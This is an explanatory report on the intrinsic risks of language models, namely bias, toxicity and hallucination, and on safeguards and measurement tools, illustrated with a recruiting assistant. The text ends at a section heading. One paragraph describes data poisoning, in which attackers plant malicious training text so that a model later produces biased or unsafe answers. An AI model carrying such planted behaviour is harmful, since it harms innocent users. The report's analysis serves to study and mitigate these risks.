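# Safety instructions and output checks for language models: bias, toxicity, hallucination and the case for layered safeguards

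## What intrinsic risks are and where safeguards can act

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, customer service desks, summarising tools and software that sorts job applications. They can hurt people without anybody intending it. In answer to an ordinary request, a model may insult the user, treat one group of people worse than another for no good reason, or state a falsehood as fact.

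Companies that build products on somebody else's model usually cannot retrain it, but they can add safety instructions to the text the model receives and check the finished answer before the user sees it. How well each measure works, and whether several work better than one, depends a good deal on how a model produces an answer.

### How a model produces an answer

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, in *The Price of Intelligence*, describe what the model has learned as a probability distribution over whole sequences of tokens, which breaks down into a product:

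P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. For example, after the words "The applicant holds a degree in", a model without other context might give "economics" and "engineering" a sizeable probability each and spread the rest over hundreds of other subjects. If the applicant's CV appears earlier in the text, most of the probability moves to the subject the CV names, but some may remain on the others.

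Applications usually sample each token at random from the model's distribution rather than always taking the most probable one. This makes the text more varied, but it also means that the same question can get different answers. Russinovich and colleagues describe a model that recalls a fact correctly 99 percent of the time. A developer who asks the question once will probably see the right answer, but a service that handles it 10,000 times will give about a hundred wrong ones.

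The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). An algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) so that its predictions fit the data better. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text. Because this stage trains the model to produce text like its training data, it learns from rude forum posts as well as polite ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual pretraining objective would lead a model to make errors even if its training data contained none.

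Post-training makes the base model usable and aims to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Developers train it further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer is correct. Post-training makes insults and fabricated claims less likely but does not rule them out, and it gives no guarantee for requests unlike those the developers tried.

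The system prompt also shapes the answer. It is a set of standing instructions that the deployer, the company that offers the product, places before the user's message. According to *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (Ayyamperumal and Ge, 2024), it may contain a role for the model, a tone, background information, an output format, and rules meant to keep answers safe and appropriate. The system prompt is text at the front of the sequence, so every later probability depends on it, and post-training has made the model more likely to follow instructions. But a rule in the system prompt works by making some continuations less likely, so it is weaker than a rule in ordinary software that a program cannot break.

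### A recruiting assistant and four places for a safeguard

A company that gets several hundred applications for each vacancy might build a recruiting assistant on a rented language model. The assistant reads each CV, summarizes it, recommends whether to shortlist the applicant and drafts a reply. Its system prompt contains the job description and instructions to be courteous, to ignore gender, age and ethnicity, and to mention only qualifications that appear in the CV. The recruiter who uses it only wants help with the applications.

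The assistant can still fail in three ways. Its draft reply to a woman with a two-year career gap may call her lazy. It may shortlist men more often than equally qualified women. Its summary may list a forklift licence that the applicant does not hold.

Safeguards against these failures can act at four points:

- **Training.** The model's developer can filter the training data or use post-training to discourage insults and guesses. The recruiting company mostly has to take the result as it comes. If it trains the model further for its own purposes, it may even do damage: IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, warns that such fine-tuning can erode the safeguards that the developer built in.
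- **Prompt.** The company can write rules into the system prompt, add examples of good answers, or supply documents on which the model should rely. Prompt-level safety is the name for any attempt to make a model safer by what its prompt contains, without a change to its weights. Filters on the user's message also belong here, though they have little to catch when the message is harmless.
- **Decoding.** Software can restrict the choice of tokens while the model is writing. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, describe LMQL, a programming interface from ETH Zurich that rules out tokens which would break a constraint set by the developer. The company could use it to make every recommendation read "shortlist", "reject" or "refer to a colleague". Constraints of this type are good at form. Whether a sentence demeans somebody is much harder to write down as a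 list of forbidden tokens.
- **Finished output.** A post-hoc check tests the complete answer before the user sees it. Dong and colleagues describe two designs. Llama Guard, from Meta, is itself a language model, which reads the request and the answer and sorts them into categories of harm that the deployer has defined. Guardrails AI compares the answer with a written specification, and if it finds an error it sends the model a corrective prompt and checks the new answer again.

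Prompt instructions and decoding constraints are both called generation-time rules here because they act while the model generates its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction between models, such as GPT-5, and systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Training changes the model, while the other three points belong to the system around it, over which a deployer has some control.

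A layer is any safeguard that a request or an answer passes through. (Ayyamperumal and Ge use the word for their own three-part scheme.) A layer can fail by letting a harmful output through, which is a miss, or by blocking a harmless request or answer, which is a false refusal. A recruiting assistant that refused to discuss any applicant would never insult one, but the company would soon stop using it.

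### What counts as an intrinsic risk

From here on, an intrinsic risk means a harmful failure that arises from the model itself in ordinary use, without an attacker or a user who wants harm. People can also provoke failures on purpose, with inputs crafted to get past a model's safeguards, but that is a separate problem with its own literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction. Its chapter on risks covers malicious use and malfunctions in separate sections, and the discussion of malfunctions puts deliberate attacks in a separate box.

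Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models*, define a related idea more formally. A "secondary risk" occurs when a request is benign (B), the answer completes the task (T) and the answer is harmful (H). In one of their examples, an assistant gives correct advice on freeing disk space and then recommends a risky command that may permanently delete files. Attacks are not secondary risks because they fail condition B. Hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that are false or that the given source does not support, fail condition T in the paper's account, because an answer built on invented content does not complete the task.

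That last step is doubtful. A CV summary written for a recruiter can be complete, well organised and useful, and still include a licence the applicant never had. People may disagree about whether the task was done, but the harm is the same either way. Intrinsic risk as defined here requires only B and H, so it includes both hallucinations and most of what Chen and colleagues call secondary risks.

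Chen and colleagues built a search program, SecLens, that varies harmless prompts and keeps the ones that draw problematic responses. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an automated judge found biased or overgeneralised additions at a rate of 18.1 percent with a random baseline and 67.5 percent with SecLens. The prompts still read naturally and any user might have typed them, so the failures are intrinsic. The higher figure measures how easily a determined tester can find these failures, not how often a recruiter would encounter them in ordinary use.

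Some other cases test the definition harder.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and sets an order of authority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a user's request for a roast should generally take priority over the default policy against abuse. A model that mocks a user at his own request has not failed. If the joke also demeans his ethnic group, which he did not ask for, the model has added that content itself, and it counts as intrinsic. If a recruiter asks for a cruel letter to an applicant, the user wants harm, and the case is misuse.

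**The deployer sets a persona.** Dong and colleagues report that certain assigned roles lead to markedly more toxic answers. Suppose the recruiting company wants directness and tells its assistant to write like a blunt old foreman. If the assistant writes with contempt instead, that is an intrinsic failure, even if the instruction was careless. If the company had told the assistant to belittle weak applicants, the harm would have started with the company, and the model's fault, if any, would be that it complied. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the model should by default follow user and developer instructions unless they fall into specific categories that call for refusal or a safer form of answer. Real system prompts will often fall between carelessness and intent, and the definition cannot classify those cases without knowing what the deployer wanted.

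Ayyamperumal and Ge count data poisoning among the risks of language models. An attacker plants malicious text in the training data so that the model will produce biased, offensive or unsafe answers, which may reach an innocent user months later. Because an attacker caused the harm, it falls outside the definition of intrinsic risk, while prejudice that the model absorbed from ordinary web pages falls inside it. The distinction matters to whoever screens the training data. It matters much less when outputs are checked, since a user who reads an insult cannot tell where it came from, and a check that recognises an insult from one source should recognise a similar one from the other.

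### Other meanings of "intrinsic"

The word has at least two other technical uses in this field, and both turn up in papers about the same failures.

In research on bias, intrinsic tests look inside the model at its embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents words. They measure whether words for one group lie closer to pleasant or unpleasant words than those for another. The Word Embedding Association Test, which Ayyamperumal and Ge describe, is an example. Extrinsic tests measure what the model does on a task. An unfair shortlist is evidence of extrinsic bias in this vocabulary, but it is still an intrinsic risk.

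Research on hallucination also uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but their meaning has changed. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces them to a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues, written with tasks such as summarising in mind. There, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. Chatbots often have no single source text, so later writers adapted the terms. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, uses "intrinsic" for content inconsistent with the user's input. Kalai and colleagues likewise call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination comes from asking DeepSeek-V3 to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". The model answered 2 or 3 in ten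 separate trials, though the word has one.

Intrinsic risks include both kinds of hallucination that Ji and colleagues distinguish, intrinsic and extrinsic. If a CV states that the applicant left university without a degree, a summary that says he has one is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source. A summary that adds a forklift licence the CV doesn't mention is an extrinsic hallucination.

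Russinovich and colleagues use "intrinsic" in another, broader sense. They apply it to three behaviours of language models: hallucination and two kinds of failure that usually involve hostile instructions. All three, they argue, follow from how the models work. But they also mention an accident that would count as intrinsic under the narrower definition, in which a customer service model receives an internal price list as background and copies all of it into an email to a customer.

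### Three catalogues of risk

This report deals mainly with three intrinsic risks, which are bias, toxicity and hallucination. Here, bias means that a model systematically treats people or groups differently in ways the task does not justify, and toxicity means insulting, hateful, threatening or demeaning language. A comparison of three catalogues supports this choice of risks. Ayyamperumal and Ge list risks for people who deploy models. Dong and colleagues review eight properties that a safeguard might have to protect or prevent. IMDA, drawing on tests by more than 30 companies, names five risks that businesses should consider before they launch an application.

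| | Ayyamperumal and Ge | Dong and colleagues | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Bias; fairness | Fairness | Bias in decision making |
| Toxicity | Introduction only | Toxicity | Part of "undesirable content" |
| Hallucination | Hallucinations | Hallucination | Hallucination and inaccuracy |
| Private data | Privacy and copyright | Privacy | Data leakage |
| Attacks | Poisoned datasets | Robustness | Vulnerability to adversarial prompts |
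| Other entries | Agentic systems; safety and reliability; explainability; non-reproducibility | Legality; out-of-distribution inputs; uncertainty | None |

The sources draw the boundaries between these risks differently. IMDA groups harmful stereotypes with toxic and illegal text under "undesirable content", and uses "bias" only for recommendations and decisions that are systematically unfair. Dong and colleagues discuss stereotypes under fairness. Ayyamperumal and Ge have no heading for toxicity and mention it only in their introduction, alongside hallucination and bias, as something any deployer would want to reduce. The sources therefore agree less about toxicity than they appear to in the table.

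Many of the remaining entries are conditions that make harm more likely or harder to foresee. Non-reproducibility, for example, does no harm by itself, but it means that a company can test a system three times and miss an insult that an applicant sees on the fourth run. The definition excludes attacks.

Models can memorise passages from their training data, including private data, and repeat them to a user who had no bad intentions. This is an intrinsic risk by any definition, but it is set aside here for a practical reason. IMDA points out that what counts as sensitive depends on the application and the data it can reach. For applications that handle confidential material, the remedy may lie outside the model and its answers. In their discussion of planted instructions, Russinovich and colleagues regard strict rules on who may see which data as the most reliable protection.

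Bias, toxicity and hallucination recur because each is a fault in the content of an answer, and because the way models learn makes each of them likely. Models learn from human writing, which contains abuse and links groups with roles. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which might complete a sentence about a likely chief executive with "he" and one about a likely secretary with "she". Where the training text has no firm pattern for a fact, it still has many patterns for how such a fact would sound, so a model can produce a plausible but false answer. Post-training works against all three faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that hallucinations have generally become less likely since January 2025, but that no combination of methods yet gives the reliability that critical uses require.

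### Where each failure becomes visible

Bias, toxicity and hallucination differ in what a person or program must examine to notice them, and this difference determines most of what safeguards can and cannot do.

Toxicity usually shows in a single text. Anyone who reads the letter that calls an applicant lazy can see what is wrong with it without reading her CV or the letters to other people. Dong and colleagues cite a common definition of a toxic response as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make someone leave a discussion, and a reader can judge that immediately. Exceptions include implied hostility and rude words in a joke that the user requested.

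Detecting a hallucination usually requires something to compare the text with, because a sentence such as "He holds a forklift licence" looks the same whether it is true or false. IMDA recommends two kinds of comparison. If testers have a correct answer, they can measure accuracy against it; if they have only source documents, they can check whether the source supports each claim, which is called grounding. Occasionally a text contradicts itself, which reveals an error without any outside reference. Russinovich and colleagues imagine a medical answer that recommends amoxicillin to patients with a penicillin allergy and in the next sentence forbids it to anyone allergic to an antibiotic. But most falsehoods from a fluent model are consistent, so they can't be detected this way.

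Bias mostly appears only across many outputs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women, all equally qualified, apply for a job, and the assistant shortlists 50 of the men and 35 of the women. Each of the 65 rejected women might receive a polite, accurate letter that names a real weakness in her application. The unfairness lies in the difference between the two totals. With only ten applicants of each sex, a result of five men and three women could easily be chance. Similarly, Dong and colleagues expect a settled definition of fairness to be based on distributions rather than single points.

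The simplest test for bias compares two outputs. IMDA suggests changing "female" to "male" on an otherwise identical CV and checking whether the model's recommendation changes. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, one changed recommendation proves little, and the tester has to repeat the comparison. A CV may also reveal an applicant's sex indirectly. IMDA notes that in Singapore, a line about completed National Service implies that the applicant is a male citizen. Some bias is clear from a single output, such as a letter claiming that women seldom cope with night shifts, which is perhaps why IMDA groups stereotypes with toxic text.

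Dong and colleagues compared six tools in 2024 and credited all of them with some ability to deal with hallucination and toxicity, but only three with any for fairness. This gap is where one would expect it, but it is modest evidence because their table records whether a function exists and not how well it works.

At the recruiting company, a post-hoc check that reads one answer at a time has enough information to catch the insulting letter, but it also needs the CV to catch the invented licence. To catch the unfair shortlist, it would have to record and compare hundreds of recommendations, and by then many of the letters would have gone out. An instruction in the system prompt applies to every application without having to detect anything, but the company still needs those hundreds of recommendations to find out whether the instruction made any difference.

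## Toxicity: harmful language from harmless prompts

Toxicity usually shows in a single text, so researchers can use a program to check thousands of answers for it. Deciding what the program should count as toxic is harder, because several kinds of text are borderline insulting, hateful, threatening or demeaning.

A toxic comment is commonly defined as one likely to make people leave a discussion, but people's reactions depend on more than the text. An applicant may take offence at a letter that politely and correctly tells her she lacks the required experience, yet the letter is not toxic, because nothing in its wording attacks her. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point to evidence that people spent less time on social media when their feeds no longer showed toxic posts. Since the same abuse can attract some readers while driving others away, whether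 people leave is a poor test of whether a text is abusive.

Some outputs only quote abuse. Suppose an employee of the recruiting company complains about a supervisor, and the assistant's summary of the complaint quotes the slur that the supervisor shouted. The summary reports abuse without adding any, but a program that checks only for the slur will give it about the same score as the supervisor's own words.

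Prejudice can also be expressed politely. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) gives an example from ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 machine-written statements about minority groups. The example claims that most members of a certain group are poor because they don't value education. It contains no rude words, but it demeans people, so it meets the definition of toxicity. It is also a case of bias. Programs that detect toxicity often miss such statements, so the rates below mostly measure open rudeness.

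### Counting toxic continuations

The usual scoring program has been the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, built a test around it that many later studies have copied:

1. They collected 100,000 sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to.
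2. They cut each sentence in half and gave the first half to a model as a prompt.
3. The model continued the prompt with up to 20 tokens. It did this 25 times for each prompt, because sampling produces different text each time.
4. Perspective scored every continuation, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

Two metrics summarise the results. Here, mᵢ is the highest score among the 25 continuations of prompt i, and N is the number of prompts.

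Expected maximum toxicity = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

Toxicity probability = (number of prompts with mᵢ ≥ 0.5) / N

The first describes how bad the worst continuation of a prompt is on average. The second gives the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. They can rank models differently, as these invented scores for four prompts show:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, prompt 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
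| Highest score, prompt 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Highest score, prompt 3 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Highest score, prompt 4 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Toxicity probability | 75% | 25% |

Model A is mildly rude in response to most prompts. Model B is usually civil but once produced something vile. A company that sends letters to applicants might well prefer Model A.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes a third metric, the toxic fraction, which is the share of all continuations that count as toxic. Unlike the other two metrics, it measures how often a user would see toxic text. If each of model A's three bad prompts had one toxic continuation in 25, its toxic fraction would be 3 percent, while its toxicity probability would be 75 percent.

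Gehman and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. The toxicity probability was 82 to 90 percent with toxic prompts and still 44 to 60 percent with non-toxic prompts. The result for non-toxic prompts became the study's best-known finding.

Toxic text is rare online, so the researchers deliberately drew a quarter of their sentences from each of four toxicity ranges. As a result, about 50,000 whole sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only about 22,000 of the prompts did. Some 28,000 of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts, more than a third, were therefore the harmless first halves of sentences that Perspective had rated toxic as a whole. The test shows that a harmless beginning can lead to abuse, but because the non-toxic prompts were not a sample of ordinary requests, it gives little indication of how often this happens in an office.

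### Replication and comparison in 2026

Surana and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-2 Small, the version used in the original study. They generated one continuation per prompt on a subset of the data, and 4.2 percent of the continuations scored 0.5 or more. In 2020 this model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 48 percent, but that figure counts prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, so the two results are compatible. If every continuation had a 2.6 percent chance of being toxic, 48 percent of prompts would produce at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ ≈ 0.48. Some prompts are much riskier than others, so the average rate must be higher than 2.6 percent to give the same result.

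They also tested DExperts, a generation-time method from 2021 that runs two extra models beside the main one. Developers have trained one of these, the expert, on non-toxic comments and the other, the anti-expert, on toxic ones. At each step the software adjusts the main model's probability for every possible token:

P(token) ∝ P_base × (P_expert / P_anti-expert)^α

Surana and colleagues set α to 1.5. If the expert gives a swear word a probability of 0.001 and the anti-expert gives it 0.01, the ratio is 0.1, and the word keeps about 3 percent of its original weight before the software rescales the probabilities. No continuation reached 0.5 with DExperts switched on, but the average time per continuation rose from 0.2 to 2 seconds.

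On prompts from ToxiGen, 1.5 percent of the continuations still counted as toxic. The researchers conclude that DExperts works less well against implicit hate. That is plausible, but the test is weak evidence because they allowed longer continuations here and reported no rate for GPT-2 without DExperts. Perspective is also poor at detecting politely worded prejudice, so the true rate may well be higher than 1.5 percent.

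GPT-2 dates from 2019 and never went through the post-training that makes a chatbot. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared seven newer open models, two of them in both a base version and an "Instruct" version with further training to follow instructions. The toxicity probabilities for those two pairs were:

| | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
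|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Instruct | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 4.7% | 79.3% |

It is not entirely clear what these percentages measure, but they look more like the 2020 metrics than the ones Zhang and colleagues describe. In their description, toxicity probability is an average score and expected maximum toxicity is the highest score a model could reach. An average can't exceed a maximum, yet base Llama's "highest" score on toxic prompts is 0.84, which is lower than its "average". Under either reading, the Instruct versions are far less toxic than the base models on harmless prompts, but their output is still largely toxic when the prompt is toxic.

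### Why a neutral prompt can end in an insult

The abuse comes mainly from the training data. Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective over the roughly eight million web documents used to train GPT-2 and rated 4.3 percent of them toxic. OpenAI had tried to exclude offensive Reddit communities with a blocklist, but at least 63,000 of the documents had also been shared in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted. Even without a prompt, the most toxic of 100 GPT-2 texts had an expected Perspective score of 0.65.

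An experiment in the same study supports a causal link between toxic training data and toxic output. Further training GPT-2 on about 150,000 non-toxic documents lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 48 to 23 percent, while training it on about as many toxic documents raised the probability to 77 percent. Banning a list of swear words during generation lowered the original 48 percent only to 43, because a model can be abusive without those words.

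The prompt determines which part of the training data matters. "So, I'm starting to think she's full" is harmless by itself, but many sentences on the web that begin like this end with an obscenity, so a model that has learned how people write will assign that ending a high probability. Gehman and colleagues found that opening quotation marks and the first words of stock phrases were typical of the harmless prompts that led every model they tested to produce toxic text.

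In newer models, the risk seems to be concentrated in a few prompts. For *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) ran 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts 100 times each through the openly available models LLaMA and OLMo. Most prompts never led to a toxic answer, and OLMo's overall rate was 0.6 percent. But one unfinished prompt about Trump supporters ("band of merry Trump-") drew toxic text from LLaMA in 27 of 100 runs and from OLMo in 3. A prompt about Hillary Clinton drew toxic text from both models in 19 of 100 runs.

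To find out which words triggered toxic text, Goethals and colleagues replaced parts of a prompt with underscores and ran it another 100 times. One prompt described an article that called on readers to fly the Confederate flag high with pride. OLMo produced toxic text in 6 of 100 runs of the original prompt. Hiding the word "Confederate" reduced this to 0, and hiding "high" reduced it to 1. The effect of hiding "Confederate" makes intuitive sense, but the effect of hiding "high" is harder to explain. It could partly be chance, since the counts are small and the researchers had picked the prompt for its high score.

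### Removing toxic directions from the hidden states

A filter has little to catch when prompts are harmless, so in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) intervene inside the model instead. Just before a model assigns probabilities to the next token, it condenses the text so far into its hidden state h, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers look for directions in this space that make toxic words more probable, then move h back along them.

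They begin with 2,000 prompts rated toxic and let the model continue each one. A classifier scores the whole continuation, then scores it again with one token missing, and so on for every token. If the score drops by at least 0.5 without a token, they label that token toxic. For each toxic token they calculate the gradient of its log-probability with respect to h, which is the direction in which a small change to h would raise the token's probability fastest. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then extracts the directions that these gradients have most in common. The researchers keep 1,024 of them as the columns of a matrix V and form P = VVᵀ. Multiplying h by P gives the part of h that lies along the toxic directions, and the software subtracts a share β of that part:

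h' = h − βPh

In two dimensions, with h = (3, 4) and a single toxic direction along the first axis, Ph is (3, 0). With β = 0.5, the new state h' is (1.5, 4), which halves the toxic component and leaves the other unchanged. The model then computes its probabilities from h' in the usual way.

Singh and colleagues tested four models on the RealToxicityPrompts challenge set, whose prompts tend to elicit toxic text. They measured toxicity with Detoxify, an open classifier, and fluency by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

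| | β | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 50.4% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 0.6 | 39.3% | 25.9% | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.3 | 50.9% | 36.2% | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.1 | 54.3% | 53.9% | 30.0 | 30.2 |

Toxicity fell by roughly 30 to 40 percent in the three larger models, but fluency also declined. Perplexity rose by more than a third for Mistral-7B-SFT, contrary to the paper's conclusion that it did not increase. Average accuracy on seven reasoning and comprehension tasks hardly changed. A variant for Mistral-7B that intervenes only when a small classifier predicts a toxic token did better on both toxicity (28.6 percent) and perplexity (8.6).

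GPT-2 Medium barely improved. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of small models, but DETOX, an earlier method in the same comparison, cut that model's toxicity from 54 to 24 percent. A simpler explanation is that subtracting βPh may have only shrunk every hidden state by a tenth. GPT-2 Medium's hidden states have 1,024 dimensions, so P would cover the entire space if the researchers kept 1,024 directions for this model too.

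The method probably works much like a soft ban on particular words. It learns only from tokens whose removal sharply lowers the toxicity score, and those are mostly swear words and insults. A polite sentence claiming that a group doesn't value education has no such token. The method also needs access to the model's hidden states, which a company that pays to use a model over the internet normally doesn't have.

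### Larger and newer models

All four of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the Llama and Mistral models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison are small too. The evidence is less direct for the large commercial models that most people use. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what developers had tested in their technical reports. It found that the reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 covered safety and stereotyping but not toxicity. Both companies have since released newer models.

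If post-training helps large models as much as it helped Llama and Mistral, current chatbots should very rarely answer an ordinary request with an insult, though this is an extrapolation. Later training can also undo some of the benefit. Kini and colleagues compared open instruction-following models with versions given extra training in step-by-step reasoning. On 1,200 toxic prompts, with a neutral system prompt, the expected toxicity score was 17.7 percent for the original models, 41.9 percent for models trained on written examples of reasoning, and 31.4 percent for models trained with rewards for good reasoning. The test included no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the retrained models also became ruder to polite users.

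### Errors in the measuring instrument

Every rate in this section depends on a classifier that makes mistakes. Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement on 100 texts by people and 100 by GPT-2. They agreed with it on 88 percent of the human texts but only 80 percent of the machine-written ones, the kind of text this section is about.

The errors also fall unevenly. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Among the faults they report:

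- Early versions rated "I am a gay man" as toxic because it named an identity.
- Perspective flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and it sometimes labels replies to hate speech as hateful. Hate that relies on background knowledge tends to get through.
- It rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.
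- It reads only the first 501 characters, so an insult at the end of a long letter would not count.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes two multilingual tests, RTP-LX and PolygloToxicityPrompts. RTP-LX covers 28 languages, with prompts that people adapted to each culture and that native speakers labelled. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, which has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, toxicity tended to be higher in languages with less available text. Translating everything into English before scoring is a common workaround, but translation can add or hide toxicity.

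Even the threshold of 0.5 is doubtful. Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw had adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. On such a dataset, a score of 0.5 gives no evidence either way. If 2 percent of the texts in a collection are toxic, a text with that score still has only about a 2 percent chance of being toxic.

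Classifiers also define toxicity differently. Detoxify treats profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's intent, so it would flag the summary that quotes a supervisor's slur. OpenAI's moderation service uses thirteen fixed categories, while Llama Guard uses a definition supplied by the deployer. Toxicity rates from different classifiers are therefore not comparable.

Toxicity rates from Perspective are also not always comparable over time, because Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every change. In February 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, and the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored old outputs in HELM, a public comparison that then covered 37 models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place although the model itself had not changed. They advise rescoring all texts together when comparing a new model with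 an old one.

Soon nobody will be able to do that with Perspective. It still runs in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a record. For new tests, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose exact version anyone can look up. Researchers who kept their old model outputs can rescore them with one of these classifiers alongside the new ones.

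## Bias: unfairness that no single answer shows

A difference in treatment counts as bias only if it is systematic and the task does not justify it. One odd rejection may be an accident of sampling, so the difference has to persist over many answers. If the job involves driving a forklift, an assistant has good reason to prefer applicants with a forklift licence, but not to prefer men.

Stereotyped wording is a related but separate problem. A model may call a woman caring and a man with the same record decisive, and still invite both to an interview. Researchers call the wording a representational harm, and the loss of a job or money an allocational harm. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points out that stereotypes can hurt people even in everyday exchanges. However, they are weak evidence about a model's decisions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) notes that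 audits often report which groups a model links to which occupations without showing that its decisions differ by group.

Accurate statements about groups, such as that US law applies the military draft only to men, are not bias either. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) separates descriptive questions, which have a factual answer, from normative ones, which depend on values. It reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. Such benchmarks may encourage false answers, like one from Anthropic's Claude that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may recognise such differences but default to treating groups the same. Ten models did better when they had to identify the relevant differences before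 deciding. Still, a true average doesn't justify a decision about an individual. Even if women take more career breaks than men, that is no reason to mark down a woman who has taken none.

Political slant concerns the opinions in a model's text. An essay that favours one party's tax policy may be slanted, but it doesn't treat one applicant worse than another. If the recruiting assistant shortlisted fewer people who had volunteered for that party, it would be biased.

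### Where definitions of fairness conflict

People who agree that a model should be fair may still disagree about what fairness means. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, lists several fairness metrics. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates for all groups, while equality of opportunity requires them only among the qualified members of each group.

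Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job that requires a forklift licence. Sixty people in group A and 40 in group B have one. An assistant that invites all the licence holders and no one else satisfies equality of opportunity, since every qualified person gets an interview, but violates demographic parity, since it invites a larger share of group A. To invite 50 from each group, it would have to turn away ten qualified people from group A and invite ten unqualified people from group B. Whenever groups differ in their share of qualified applicants, a perfectly accurate assistant can't satisfy both metrics. The choice between them depends partly on why the shares differ, which the applications alone won't show.

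A common US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, uses only selection rates. It divides the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, and a result below 0.8 is a warning sign. In the forklift example, the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67.

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, applied this rule to about 10,000 real applications with names and other personal details removed. GPT-4o scored 76.6 percent of Asian applicants above the cut-off but only 59.3 percent of Native American applicants, a ratio of 0.77. Across nine general-purpose models, the lowest ratio by race ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, compared with 0.96 for a specialised hiring model. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells the specialised model, so they had an interest in this result. The cause of the differences is also unclear, because the general models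 may have reacted to traces of race in the remaining text, or the groups may have differed in relevant experience.

### The matched-pair test

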